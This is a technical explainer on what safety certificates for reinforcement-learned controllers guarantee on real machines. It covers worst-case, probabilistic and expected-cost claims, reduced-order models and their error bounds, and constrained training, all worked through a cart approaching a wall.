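# Safety certificates for reinforcement-learned controllers, and what they are worth on the real plant

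## What a safety certificate says about a learned controller

A controller is the part of a machine that sets the motor commands many times a second. Engineers traditionally derive it from equations of motion. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to control the machine by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts itself to increase the total reward. A high score in training does not guarantee that the machine will keep clear of people, walls or its own mechanical limits. A safety certificate is meant to provide that guarantee. It is a proof or a statistical bound supporting the claim that a stated closed loop (the controller together with the system it acts on) satisfies a stated safety property under stated assumptions.

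*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) uses "certification" in its regulatory sense, for a procedure in which a third party gives written assurance that a product meets specified requirements. A mathematical certificate can serve as evidence in such a procedure, but it can also exist even if no authority has looked at it.

### Plant, model, policy and closed loop

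The plant is the physical system being controlled, including its actuators and sensors, such as a car with its brakes and radar. The model is a mathematical or simulated representation of the plant. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) gives a general model as x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), where x is the state, u is the control action, w is noise, and k counts time steps. The state is the list of numbers, such as positions, speeds and angles, from which the model computes what happens next. The policy is the learned rule, now usually a neural network, that maps measurements to control actions.

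A policy forms a closed loop with the plant or model it controls, because each action changes the state and the new state determines the next action. The same policy therefore belongs to at least two closed loops, one with the plant and one with a model. The certificate is almost always about the loop with the model, even though the people who need protecting are near the real plant.

Engineers train the controller on the model for practical reasons. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, note that collecting data on hardware takes a very long time and can itself cause unsafe behaviour, and that detailed simulators are so slow that learning takes a lot of computing time. So engineers often simplify the full-order model, which is the most detailed one in use and includes every state they consider relevant,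 to a reduced-order model with fewer states. *CBF-RL* (2025), a method for training robots, describes this reduction as a projection that keeps only a few features, such as the position of the robot's centre of mass. A rollout is one run of a closed loop from a sampled initial state, either simulated or real.

### Safe sets and invariant sets

The safe set contains the states that the system is allowed to occupy. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes it with a function h of the state that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For a vehicle near a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. The paper defines a closed loop as safe with respect to a set if every trajectory that starts in the set remains in it. A set with this property is called invariant.

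A safe set need not be invariant. A car one metre from a wall and heading for it at 30 m/s is still in the set "not touching the wall", and no controller will keep it there. A proof therefore has to find a set that contains every initial state, contains no unsafe state, and is invariant under the closed loop, which is how Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, set out the task. The usual tool is a barrier function, a function like h whose rate of change obeys a condition that stops the state from crossing the boundary. (Dawson and colleagues give h the opposite sign, negative inside, and the literature has never settled on one convention.)

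### The five parts of a certificate

Every certificate has five parts: the property it certifies, the closed loop it applies to, the initial states, the disturbances allowed, and the horizon, meaning the length of time covered. If any part is missing, the claim is not definite enough to check.

A benchmark from a yearly verification exercise shows all five. In Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, four software tools try to prove properties of closed loops that contain neural networks. One problem concerns adaptive cruise control, where a car follows another. The property is that the gap between them never falls below 10 m plus 1.4 seconds' worth of travel at the follower's current speed. The closed loop consists of equations for the position, speed and acceleration of both cars, together with a network of five layers of 20 neurons that issues a new acceleration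 command every 0.1 s. The initial states are ranges: the follower drives at 30 to 30.2 m/s, the lead car at 32 to 32.2 m/s, and the positions put the gap between 79 and 100 m. For a disturbance, the lead car suddenly brakes, with an acceleration command of −2. The horizon is 5 s. (This network comes from model predictive control, which optimises over a predicted future, and not from reinforcement learning. The statement would have the same form either way.)

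At 30 m/s the required gap is 52 m, so even the smallest starting gap the benchmark allows exceeds it by about 27 m. A proof for this benchmark would not cover a starting gap of 60 m, a lead car that brakes harder than the benchmark assumes, or anything after the first five seconds.

Readers are most likely to skim the description of the closed loop, which can differ between tools. One of the four tools, immrax, handles only continuous feedback, so for that tool the exercise treats the network as if it updated its command at every instant instead of holding it for 0.1 s. A proof from immrax would therefore cover a slightly different loop from a proof by another tool, even though the benchmark has the same name. The disturbance set is also worth checking, because it can be very small. Another problem in the exercise, a simple steered vehicle, allows an acceleration error of at most 0.0001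 either way, which a gentle slope would exceed.

A safety certificate can hold regardless of what a controller learns and still depend on the model of the plant. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026), a drone's learning program only chooses among a finite library of feedback laws, and the same set is invariant under any switching between them. The certificate therefore holds however badly the program learns, but it holds "under the nominal closed-loop model", so doubt remains about how well that model matches the real drone.

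Besides its five parts, a certificate depends on the conditions of the theorem that produced it. Brunke and colleagues remark that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem. Sometimes these are known not to hold. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound on constraint violation during training and then train policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone. They state that their experiments do not meet some of the theorem's conditions, including the required number of rollouts. The robots performed well, but the theorem is not a reason to expect that they will continue to.

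### Three claims that share the word "safe"

The strongest claim is invariance, meaning that the state never leaves the safe set, from any allowed initial state and under any allowed disturbance. A certificate that holds for all of these initial states and disturbances is called a worst-case certificate. Brunke and colleagues rank this kind of hard constraint highest on a three-level safety scale.

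A probabilistic certificate bounds the chance of a violation instead, often with a confidence level that expresses how far to trust a bound computed from a finite number of rollouts. The version that Rabiei and colleagues use requires that

P(the state is in the safe set at every step from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − δ,

so that the system leaves the safe set with probability at most δ over T steps. They keep T finite because noise without an upper limit, such as Gaussian noise, generally rules out a guarantee for all time: sooner or later a large enough kick arrives. Suppose a controller runs at 50 steps a second and the chance of leaving the safe set is one in 10,000 at each step. Over ten seconds the chance of a violation is about 5%, and over an hour a violation is practically certain. A value of δ means little without its T.

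Bounding the probability that a whole rollout is safe is stronger than bounding the probability of safety at each time step separately, as the middle level of the scale from Brunke and colleagues does. A controller with a 99% chance of being safe at each of 100 steps could complete 99% of rollouts without a violation, if all the violations fall in the same 1% of rollouts. But if the violations fall in different rollouts at different steps, every rollout may contain one.

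The remaining claim concerns an expected discounted cost:

E[Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ ξ.

Here c is a cost between 0 and 1 for the state s and action a at step t, γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later costs less weight, and ξ is the limit. Maximising reward subject to such a limit is a constrained Markov decision process. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort the field's constraints into seven formulations and count this one among the most popular. It is attractive because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so an algorithm can combine the two into one weighted sum. Wachi and colleagues also note a weakness, that an expectation describes only average safety.

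An expected-cost claim can hold even for a policy that crashes every time. Suppose a policy drives a cart into a wall 300 steps into every rollout. Contact incurs a cost of 1 and ends the rollout, γ is 0.99, and the limit ξ is 0.1. The discounted cost is 0.99^300, or about 0.049, which is less than half the limit. The policy satisfies the expected-cost claim, but it fails invariance and has a failure probability of 100%. Discounting gives late crashes little weight. Averaging has a similar effect even without discounting, since a policy that hits the wall once in every 20 rollouts has an expected cost of 0.05, which is also within the limit.

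Much of the literature limits the probability of failure by limiting an expected cost. If each step outside the safe set has a cost of 1 and costs are not discounted, the expected cost is the expected number of unsafe steps, which is at least the probability that any unsafe step occurs. Keeping the expected cost below δ therefore keeps the failure probability below δ, and Rabiei and colleagues set up their training problem this way. Discounting weakens the guarantee. Mestres and colleagues, who scale the cost limit to suit the discount, show that the guaranteed bound grows from δ to δκ, where κ is the average of γ^(−k) for k from 0 to T. For γ = 0.99 and 500 steps (ten seconds at 50 steps a second), κ is about 30, so a constraint that looks like a 1% limit on failure guarantees only a limit of about 30%.

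A low failure probability does not guarantee a low expected cost. A policy that fails in 1% of rollouts, but stays outside the safe set for 500 steps whenever it fails, has an expected cost of 5. It meets a 1% failure limit but exceeds the matching cost limit of 0.01 by a factor of 500. Limiting the expected cost is therefore stricter than limiting the failure probability, and it can rule out acceptable policies. Mestres and colleagues still used the cost limit in their experiments, because constraining the probability directly tended to stall learning.

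A limit on a sum is the right constraint for hazards that depend on a total rather than on any single moment. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use must stay below its battery charge until it reaches a charging station. Limiting only the expected total is a poor fit, however, because a car that uses less than its charge on average can still run out of charge on a cold day. Wachi and colleagues list a more suitable formulation, which requires the accumulated cost to stay below the limit with probability one.

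### Where the model and the plant part ways

Model mismatch is any difference between the certified model and the plant, in dynamics, sensing, timing or environment. It does not make a certificate false. The theorem about the model remains a theorem, and the plant is no longer the thing it describes. The main sources are these:

- Omitted states: a quadrotor has to tilt before it accelerates sideways, but the reduced model that Rabiei and colleagues train on treats the commanded tilt as if the aircraft already had it.
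- Wrong parameters: a robot picks up a parcel whose mass distribution nobody has measured.
- Disturbances outside the allowed set: a drone flies into the turbulence from another drone's propellers.
- Sensor faults: a joint encoder with a constant offset reports a leg angle that the leg does not have.
- Sampling and delay: at 30 m/s the car in the cruise-control benchmark covers 3 m between one command and the next, before any delay in transmission.
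- Actuator limits: a drone whose rotors already run at full thrust cannot climb harder, whatever the policy commands.
- Numerical rounding: a motor controller that stores a position on a 100 m track in 16 bits works in steps of about 1.5 mm, and a proof in exact arithmetic takes no account of them.

Mismatch between the model and the plant weakens some of the three claims more than others. Rabiei and colleagues observe that a cumulative cost tends to worsen gradually as the two diverge, whereas a policy that always stays in the safe set on the reduced model can leave it on the full-order one. A position error that adds only a little to an average cost is still a violation at the boundary of the safe set. According to Ames and colleagues, if noise or modelling error pushes the state out of the set, a controller that satisfies their barrier condition drives it back towards the set. This helps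 if the state can leave the set briefly without harm, as when a car crosses a lane marking, but it helps less if the boundary is a wall.

### A cart and a wall

The simplest system that shows the problem is a cart on a straight track that ends at a wall. The distance to the wall is d, in metres, and the safe set is d ≥ 0. In the reduced model, the cart reaches any commanded velocity v instantly, so d' = v, where d' is the rate of change of d and negative v means motion towards the wall. The policy is v = −αd, with a constant α > 0, so the cart slows as it nears the wall. A learning program rewarded for stopping near the wall could well find a similar policy, but it would be encoded in the weights of a network, whereas anyone can check the written rule by hand.

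d' = −αd, so d(t) = d(0)·e^(−αt).

Since e^(−αt) is positive for every t, d(0) ≥ 0 gives d(t) ≥ 0 for all t ≥ 0 and every α > 0.

That is a complete worst-case certificate. It shows that d ≥ 0 holds for the closed loop d' = −αd, from every initial state with d(0) ≥ 0 and over an infinite horizon. It assumes there are no disturbances. With α = 1 per second, a steady drift of 5 cm/s towards the wall would bring the cart to rest at d = −0.05 m, five centimetres past the point of contact. The rule also meets the barrier condition of Ames and colleagues, h' ≥ −αh with h = d, with equality, so it gives the fastest approach that the condition permits for a given α.

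With α = 1, a cart 2 m from the wall starts at 2 m/s. It is 0.74 m from the wall after one second and 0.10 m after three. With α = 50, it starts at 100 m/s. The two-line proof holds for both values, and nothing in the reduced model favors the smaller one.

On the plant, the drive needs time to respond. The rule now sets only a command, u = −αd, and the actual velocity follows it with a lag τ = 0.2 s:

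v' = (u − v)/τ.

After a sudden change in the command u, the velocity v makes up about 63% of the difference in 0.2 s and 95% in 0.6 s. The plant therefore has two states, d and v, but the proof covers only a cart whose v always equals u.

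## Choosing a reduced model and bounding what it leaves out

Putting the cart's velocity back into its model adds one equation. A walking robot or the air flowing over a wing has far more states, and the computation needed for training and proof depends on how many of them the model includes.

Training on a detailed model can be slow because a single scenario can take hours to days to simulate, according to *Reduced-Order Models* (Ghosh, 2026), a position paper on the history of such models. The computation needed for a proof grows even faster with the number of states. A simple way to check a barrier condition is to test it at every point of a grid and bound how much it can change between the points. With 100 grid values per state, the two-state cart needs 10,000 checks, and a pair of cars with six states needs a trillion. Other methods are more efficient than a grid, but *Latent Representations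 for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that constructing a barrier function is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast on every large problem. For some systems, a reduced model is unavoidable. A fluid has infinitely many states in principle, while *Modelling for Robust Feedback Control of Fluid Flows* (Jones, Heins and colleagues, 2015) puts the practical limit for a controller at about 100 states.

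### Keeping the dominant directions

In proper orthogonal decomposition, engineers record snapshots of the full state, such as the temperature at many points in a room, and compute the few patterns, or modes, that account for most of the variation. A weighted sum of these modes approximates any snapshot. The weights become the states of the reduced model, and projecting the original equations onto the modes gives equations for how the weights change. Ghosh recounts how Aubry, Holmes, Lumley and Stone used a handful of modes in this way to reproduce the bursts of turbulence in a fluid near a wall.

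The method's known weakness is that the modes can change shape when a controller acts on the system, which is the situation the model is supposed to predict. In the cart example, suppose the recorded runs all come from a slow policy with α = 0.1. After the first fraction of a second, the velocity in those runs is almost exactly −0.1 times the distance, so the data lie almost on a line in the plane of d and v, and a single mode captures nearly all the variation. Dropping the velocity therefore seems justified. But a faster policy moves the system off that line, and the reduced model can't represent this because it has no separate state for velocity.

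According to Ghosh, Turk and Pentland's early face-recognition system measured the distance between each new image and its projection onto the modes, and rejected images that the modes could not reproduce. This check takes little computation, and a controller can run it on its measurements. It detects states that the reduced model cannot represent, but it does not bound the prediction error.

### Balanced truncation and its error bound

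Balanced truncation chooses directions by how strongly the input can drive them and how strongly they affect the output. It applies to linear systems of the form

x' = Ax + bu, y = cx,

where u is the input, y is the output of interest, and A, b and c are constant matrices. Reiter, Embree and Gugercin (2020), in *On the balanced truncation error bound and sign parameters from arrowhead realizations*, set out the theory, which leads to this procedure:

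1. Solve AP + PAᵀ + bbᵀ = 0 for the matrix P, which is large in directions where a small input moves the state a long way.
2. Solve AᵀQ + QA + cᵀc = 0 for the matrix Q, which is large in directions that have a strong effect on the output.
3. Change coordinates so that P and Q become the same diagonal matrix. Its entries σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₙ are the Hankel singular values, one for each state. A small value marks a state that is both hard to reach and hard to observe.
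4. Delete the states with the smallest values.

If the full system is stable and has no redundant states, the reduced system is also stable, and the error is at most twice the sum of the discarded values (counting repeated values once):

‖G − G_r‖ ≤ 2(σ_{r+1} + … + σₙ).

Here G is the full system, G_r is the reduced system with r states, and the norm ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a system amplifies a sine wave of any frequency. Reiter and colleagues build a four-state example with singular values 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01:

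| States kept | Error bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 2.22 | 1.78 |

The full system turns a constant input of 1 into an output of 21.78, so two of the four states reproduce its behaviour to within about 1%. *A Balanced Truncation Primer* points out that engineers can use the bound to compute the worst error for a given number of states, or to find how many states they need to keep the error tolerable.

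The theorem has strict conditions. *Infinite-dimensional bilinear and stochastic balanced truncation with error bounds* (2018) notes that no such bound, linear in the discarded values, holds for stochastic systems. *Gramians for a New Class of Nonlinear Control Systems Using Koopman* (2025) extends the method to some nonlinear systems by rewriting them in coordinates where they are nearly linear. Its error bound includes a penalty for the part that remains nonlinear, and this penalty grows without limit as that part approaches the largest size for which the stability argument works. Near that size, the actual error may still be small, but the bound is too large to be useful.

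The cart's position fails the stability condition because a constant velocity command moves the cart without limit. *H₂-gap model reduction for stabilizable and detectable systems* (Breiten, Beattie and Gugercin, 2019) defines a different error measure for systems like this one, using related closed loops.

### Why an open-loop bound does not settle safety

The cart's drive, from the command u to the velocity v, is stable on its own, so the balanced truncation theorem applies to it. This one-state system has P = 1/(2τ) and Q = τ/2, so its Hankel singular value is √(PQ) = 1/2. The reduced cart model sets the velocity to its equilibrium value, v = u, instead of deleting it. Reiter and colleagues note that the same error bound holds for this kind of reduction, so the bound is 2 × 1/2 = 1.

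The actual error is also 1, because at very high frequencies the drive barely responds while the reduced model follows the command perfectly. But this error does not depend on τ, so it is the same for a drive with a lag of 2 milliseconds as for one with a lag of 2 seconds. With α = 1, a cart with the shorter lag stops at the wall and a cart with the longer lag runs into it, so an engineer cannot use this error to determine which cart is safe.

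An open-loop bound compares two systems that receive the same input. In a closed loop their inputs differ, because an error in the output changes the policy's next action, which changes the next output. Feedback can shrink the error or make it grow. The bound also limits the error's total energy over time, but even a brief error can cause a crash.

*Low-Order Control Design using a Reduced-Order Model with a Stability Constraint* (2018) warns that a controller designed on a reduced model can make the full-order model unstable. *Linear Reduced Order Model Predictive Control* (2020) acknowledges that one of its design methods does not guarantee stability. Both papers describe a compromise in which the engineer optimises the controller on the reduced model, where each evaluation takes little computation, and requires stability on the full-order model. This rules out some bad controllers but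 does not guarantee safety, because a cart under stable control can still hit a wall.

Another option is to reduce the closed loop instead of one component. *Accurate Reduced-Order Models for Heterogeneous Coherent Generators* (2019) compares the two approaches on a model of power-station generators. For the same number of states, truncating the closed loop gave smaller errors on every measure than truncating the turbine alone. This is harder with a learned policy, because the closed loop does not exist until training has finished, and the reduced model was meant to make training practical. Jones and colleagues get closer to what a designer needs by giving each low-order fluid model a bound on how much the closed loop degrades.

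### The cart with its lag

Substituting u = −αd into v' = (u − v)/τ, and writing v as d', gives the equation of the closed loop with the lag included:

τd'' + d' + αd = 0.

Solutions of the form e^(st) require τs² + s + α = 0, so

s = (−1 ± √(1 − 4ατ)) / (2τ).

If ατ is at most 1/4, both values of s are real and negative, and a cart released from rest approaches the wall without ever crossing it. With τ = 0.2 s, this means that α can be at most 1.25 per second. If ατ is greater than 1/4, the cart swings past the wall's position and back. The damping ratio ζ, which measures how quickly the swings die out, is 1/(2√(ατ)), and the first swing carries the cart past the wall by a fraction exp(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²)) of its starting distance. For a cart released from rest 2 m away:

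| α (per second) | ατ | Overshoot | Distance past the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | none | none |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.7% | 0.03 m |
| 5 | 1 | 16% | 0.33 m |
| 50 | 10 | 60% | 1.21 m |

At α = 5 the damping ratio is 0.5, and in the equation's solution the cart travels 0.33 m into the wall. An actual cart would hit the wall after about half a second, at about 3 m/s. The closed loop is stable, so without the wall the swings would die out and the cart would settle at d = 0. The certificate holds for the reduced model at every α > 0, including α = 5, but the plant still crashes.

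For small α, a proof that includes the lag is still short. With α = 1 the two values of s are −1.38 and −3.62. Define w = v + 3.62d. The equations of motion give w' = −1.38w, so w stays non-negative if it starts that way. Then d' = w − 3.62d ≥ −3.62d, so d stays non-negative too. The invariant set is therefore

d ≥ 0 and v ≥ −3.62d.

A cart 2 m from the wall is safe at approach speeds up to 7.2 m/s and hits the wall at any higher speed. The reduced certificate could not include this condition because velocity is not a state of the reduced model.

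### Separating fast states from slow ones

The product ατ compares two time scales. The policy moves the cart over a time of about 1/α, while the drive settles over a time of about τ, so ατ is the ratio of the drive's time scale to the policy's. Singular perturbation theory studies systems in which some states settle much faster than others. It writes them as

x' = f(x, z, u), εz' = g(z, x, u),

where x contains the slow states, z contains the fast ones, and a smaller ε makes the fast states faster. The reduced model replaces z by the equilibrium value it would reach if x and u stood still. For the cart, x is the distance, z is the velocity, ε is τ, and the equilibrium is v = u.

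Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026), in *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety*, prove conditions under which a certificate for the reduced model carries over to the full system. The safety limits must involve only the slow states. If the slow states and the input stood still, the fast states would have to converge exponentially to their equilibrium. The policy must also satisfy the barrier condition on the reduced model with something to spare:

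h' ≥ −αh + η, with η > 0.

(The theorem allows a more general function of h in place of αh.) The full system then has an invariant set inside the safe set whenever ε is below a threshold given by an explicit formula. Di Gregorio and colleagues construct this set by subtracting a penalty from h. The penalty is zero while the fast states are near equilibrium and grows as they move away, so a system whose fast states are far from equilibrium has to start further from the boundary. They also prove that the invariant set never shrinks as ε decreases, and that in the limit it fills the region certified on the reduced model.

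The requirement that η be positive excludes the original cart. Its policy leaves nothing to spare, so η is zero and the theorem does not apply, although the direct calculation shows that the cart is safe from rest for ατ up to 1/4. Aiming to stop a distance m short of the wall, with u = −α(d − m), gives η = αm. For starting distances up to D, with D at least 2m, the formula for the threshold then works out to

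ατ < m/D.

With m = 0.1 m, D = 2 m and τ = 0.2 s, the theorem requires α to be below 0.25 per second. Solving the equation of motion directly shows that the same cart, released from rest 2 m from the wall, stays clear of it for α up to about 2.7 per second. The theorem's limit is about ten times lower because it must also hold for nonlinear systems and a set of starting velocities.

Di Gregorio and colleagues also simulate a two-joint robot arm, with the motor currents as the fast states and the motors' electrical inductance as ε. They design the controller on a model in which the currents respond instantly, then test it with ten inductance values between 0.001 and 0.035. The arm avoids five obstacles and stays within its joint limits when the inductance is small, but breaks the safety limits when it is large. In another simulation, the fast part is an optimisation algorithm that keeps updating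 the commands to a six-joint arm. Safety fails when the algorithm converges too slowly, so slow computation can invalidate a certificate just as a slow motor can.

The analysis assumes the designer can choose the inductance, but an engineer who has already bought the motors cannot change it. That engineer can only slow the policy down, which for the cart means a smaller α, or add a fast low-level controller that makes the plant respond more quickly. A learning program rewarded more for arriving sooner will tend towards a large α unless something in training discourages it.

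### Learned coordinates

A neural network can also choose the reduced states. An encoder network E compresses the full state x into a few latent coordinates z = E(x), and another network predicts how z changes. The policy acts on z. Lutkus and colleagues ask when a barrier function h for the latent model guarantees anything about the original system. They define an error γ as the largest difference, over a given set of states, between the true rate of change of E(x) and the rate that the latent model predicts. If h changes by at most L per unit of z, the barrier condition on the original system weakens to

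h' ≥ −αh − Lγ,

and the set that the system cannot leave grows from h ≥ 0 to h ≥ −Lγ/α. The guarantee is still useful if this larger set lies within the safe set.

Lutkus and colleagues apply the result to two cars that must not collide. The full state has six numbers, the position and heading of each car. The latent state has three, the relative position of the cars and the heading of the one under control. An unmodelled disturbance can change the controlled car's velocity by up to 1 unit, so γ = 1, and with L = 1 and α = 2 the extra margin is 0.5. To keep the cars 4.5 units apart, they set the controller's minimum distance to 5. In simulation the margin was enough, even with a disturbance that always pushed the cars together. They wrote the encoder by hand, which made γ easy to find.

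With a learned encoder, γ is much harder to establish. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, they trained networks to compress four states into two and estimated γ by evaluating the error on a grid, which they say is not a rigorous verification. Compression can also give a safe state and an unsafe one the same latent coordinates, in which case the latent safe set has to exclude both. Ghosh argues that such learned models rarely come with error bounds that hold before anyone acts on a prediction, and that this keeps them out of critical systems more than poor accuracy does.

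A single worst-case error can also be too crude to be useful. If the encoder keeps the lagged cart's distance and drops its velocity, the error at any moment is |v + αd|. For a cart at rest 2 m from the wall, this is 2α, so Lγ/α is at least 2 m. At best, this guarantees only that the cart goes no more than 2 m into the wall, however small α is. The calculation treats the initial error as if it lasted forever. Singular perturbation theory gives a useful answer for the same cart because it accounts for the error shrinking as the drive catches up.

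### Letting the safety constraint choose the order

Engineers usually choose the order of a reduced model, meaning its number of states, by how well the model predicts performance. *Safety-Aware Dimension Selection for Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control* (Asadi and Sharma, 2026) starts from that choice and increases the order whenever a safety constraint requires it. The starting order is the smallest number of directions that accounts for a set share of the performance measure's sensitivity to the state. The paper uses model predictive control, in which the controller plans N inputs ahead, applies the first, and then plans again. A predictive controller can also serve as a run-time filter for a learned policy.

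For each candidate order, the controller computes an error envelope, which is a limit r(j) on how far the reduced prediction can be from the full-order model after j steps. It runs the full-order model for one step to get r(1) exactly, and then applies the rule

r(j+1) = ρ·r(j) + δ(j).

The constant ρ limits how much the full-order model can stretch the distance between two states in one step. The defect δ(j) is a computable bound on the new error that the reduced model adds at step j. If ρ is greater than 1, existing errors grow as new ones are added. In Asadi and Sharma's test, ρ is 1.215 and the controller plans six steps ahead. With an error of 0.01 after the first step and a defect of 0.01 at every later step, the error would grow to about 0.10 by the sixth step.

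The envelope then tightens the barrier constraints. If x̂(j) is the predicted state and L is the most that h can change per unit of distance, the controller requires

h(x̂(j+1)) − L·r(j+1) ≥ β·(h(x̂(j)) + L·r(j)),

where β is a constant between 0 and 1. The left side is the lowest value that h could have at the next step, and the right side is β times the highest value it could have now. If the inequality holds, the full-order model satisfies h(x(j+1)) ≥ β·h(x(j)), wherever it lies within the envelope. The final predicted state, together with its envelope, must also fit inside a small region where a simple backup controller is known to be safe. The controller tries the orders one after another and accepts the first for which it can verify a plan that meets all these constraints. If none works, it follows the rest of its last verified plan and then switches to the backup controller.

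The test system is artificial, with 160 states and mild nonlinearity. Its state must stay within a distance of 1 from the origin while a reference signal rises from 0.20 to 0.95 and later falls. The performance criterion gave order 1 throughout. A controller that used this order without the safety constraints repeatedly let the state cross the boundary. The certified controller kept the state inside, and in a representative run it raised the order to as high as 32 near the boundary and lowered it afterwards. It began to add states before the uncertified controller reached the boundary, because the constraints apply to the whole six-step prediction. Over 240 updates from five random starting states, the certified controller typically needed less computing time than a controller fixed at order 32 or one that used all 160 states.

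At one critical step, Asadi and Sharma computed the error envelope at the end of the horizon for a range of orders, and found that adding states could make it larger before it became smaller. With balanced truncation, the bound falls with every state kept, but here the states are ordered by their effect on performance, and each one is not guaranteed to improve the prediction of the full state. Engineers therefore have to check each order separately, even if they have already certified a lower one.

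Asadi and Sharma assume that the controller measures all 160 states at every step and that the plant behaves exactly like the full-order model, with no disturbances. They could also calculate a valid ρ because they built the system to have known limits, which nobody can do for an existing machine. Their method guarantees only the safety of the 160-state model. The envelope at order 160 is zero by definition, and it would still be zero if the plant had a 161st state, such as a lag in its drive.

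## Training a policy under safety constraints

Rewarding the cart for arriving sooner raises its α, so something else in training has to lower it. Engineers can subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every unsafe step, but they have to guess its size. The fastest policy can hit the wall and still score well if the penalty is too small, and the cart barely moves if it is too large. In a constrained Markov decision process, the engineer instead sets a limit on a cost, such as the expected number of unsafe steps, and the training algorithm adjusts the penalty until the policy meets the limit.

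### The constrained problem and its multiplier

Write J(π) for the expected reward of a policy π, C(π) for its expected cost and ξ for the limit. The standard approach moves the constraint C(π) ≤ ξ into the objective, which gives the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − ξ), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost, in units of reward. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and correcting the price:

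λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − ξ)),

where η is a step size. While the policy exceeds the limit, the price rises. Once the cost drops below the limit, the price falls again, though never below zero. With ξ = 0.1, η = 0.5 and a cost of 0.3, one update adds 0.1 to λ.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the result that, if at least one policy stays strictly below the constraint limit, the penalised problem with the right penalty weight has the same optimal value as the constrained problem. This result covers the set of all policies that choose actions with probabilities depending on the current state. A network of fixed size can represent only some of these policies, and training may not find the best of them. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that its Lagrangian algorithm ensures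 safety only when it converges to a solution, not while it is learning, which is another reason to train in simulation.

In most of its experiments, *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule that has no multiplier. If the estimated cost is above the limit, the next update lowers the cost and ignores the reward. Otherwise it raises the reward. With either rule, the estimate of C(π) typically comes from a second network, the cost critic, which learns to predict future cost from simulated experience. Neither rule bounds the critic's error, so the true C(π) may exceed the limit even when the estimate does not.

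The constraint also has no effect on a model that cannot crash. On the reduced cart model, no α > 0 causes a collision, so λ falls to zero and the program chooses the largest α available. Some values of α produce collisions and a positive λ only after the engineer adds the lag to the training model.

### From counting unsafe steps to bounding failure

Engineers usually want to limit the probability of failure, but learning programs seldom do this directly. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) explains that a program can estimate this probability from experience but has no straightforward way to optimise a policy with respect to it. Ordinary algorithms can handle a sum of costs instead, because it has the same form as a sum of rewards.

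Let c_t be 1 if the state at step t is unsafe and 0 otherwise, for steps 0 to T. Then

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ Σ P(c_t = 1) = E[Σ c_t].

The inequality is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The equality holds because the expected value of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. So if the expected number of unsafe steps over the whole horizon is at most δ, the failure probability is also at most δ. The steps need not be independent, which matters because a cart that is inside the wall at one step is usually still there at the next.

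*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) removes the slack that long violations leave in this bound by assigning a cost only to the first violation and then ending the rollout. The undiscounted expected cost is then exactly the probability of failure. The paper also shows that the discounted cost in this setting is the probability of failing before a random stopping time. With γ = 0.99, the stopping time averages about 100 steps, or two seconds at 50 steps a second. The policy that crashed 300 steps into every rollout had a discounted cost of only 0.049 because the stopping time reaches step 300 in 4.9% of cases.

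A common implementation choice breaks the argument. The program divides the total cost by the number of steps and then applies the limit to the average:

E[Σ c_t] / (T + 1) ≤ 0.025.

A limit of 0.025 on the average cost per step permits 2.5% of all steps to be unsafe, which is not the same as limiting the risk of failure to 2.5%. In a rollout of 500 steps, it allows 12.5 unsafe steps on average. A policy that drives the cart into the wall 12 steps before the end of every rollout has an average cost of 0.024, so it meets the limit even though it always crashes. The union bound still holds, but it only limits the probability of failure to at most 12.5, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

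*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that the average fraction of safe steps has to be at least 1 − δ/(T + 1). With δ = 0.025 and 500 steps, this limits the average cost to 0.00005, or one unsafe step in 20,000. Using δ itself as the limit would be 500 times too lenient. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* makes the general point that meeting the averaged constraint at 1 − δ is necessary for safety at that level but not sufficient.

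Training with the correct limit is harder. A policy at the limit averages one unsafe step per 40 rollouts, so most small batches of experience contain no unsafe steps and the critic has little to learn from. The algorithm used by As and colleagues failed to find a policy that satisfied a cost limit of zero for a model race car.

### Filtering actions during training

Another option is to correct unsafe actions before they reach the simulator. *CBF-RL* does this with a barrier function h on a reduced model that follows velocity commands exactly. If a is the gradient of h and b = −αh, a proposed velocity v is acceptable when a·v ≥ b. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the nearest acceptable velocity:

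v_safe = v + (b − a·v)·a/‖a‖².

For the cart, h = d and a = 1, so the filter raises any command below −αd to −αd. With α = 1 and half a metre to the wall, a command of −2 m/s becomes −0.5 m/s. The formula needs no numerical optimisation, so it can run in 4,096 simulations at once. The method also lowers the reward whenever the filter corrects a command, and larger corrections lower it more.

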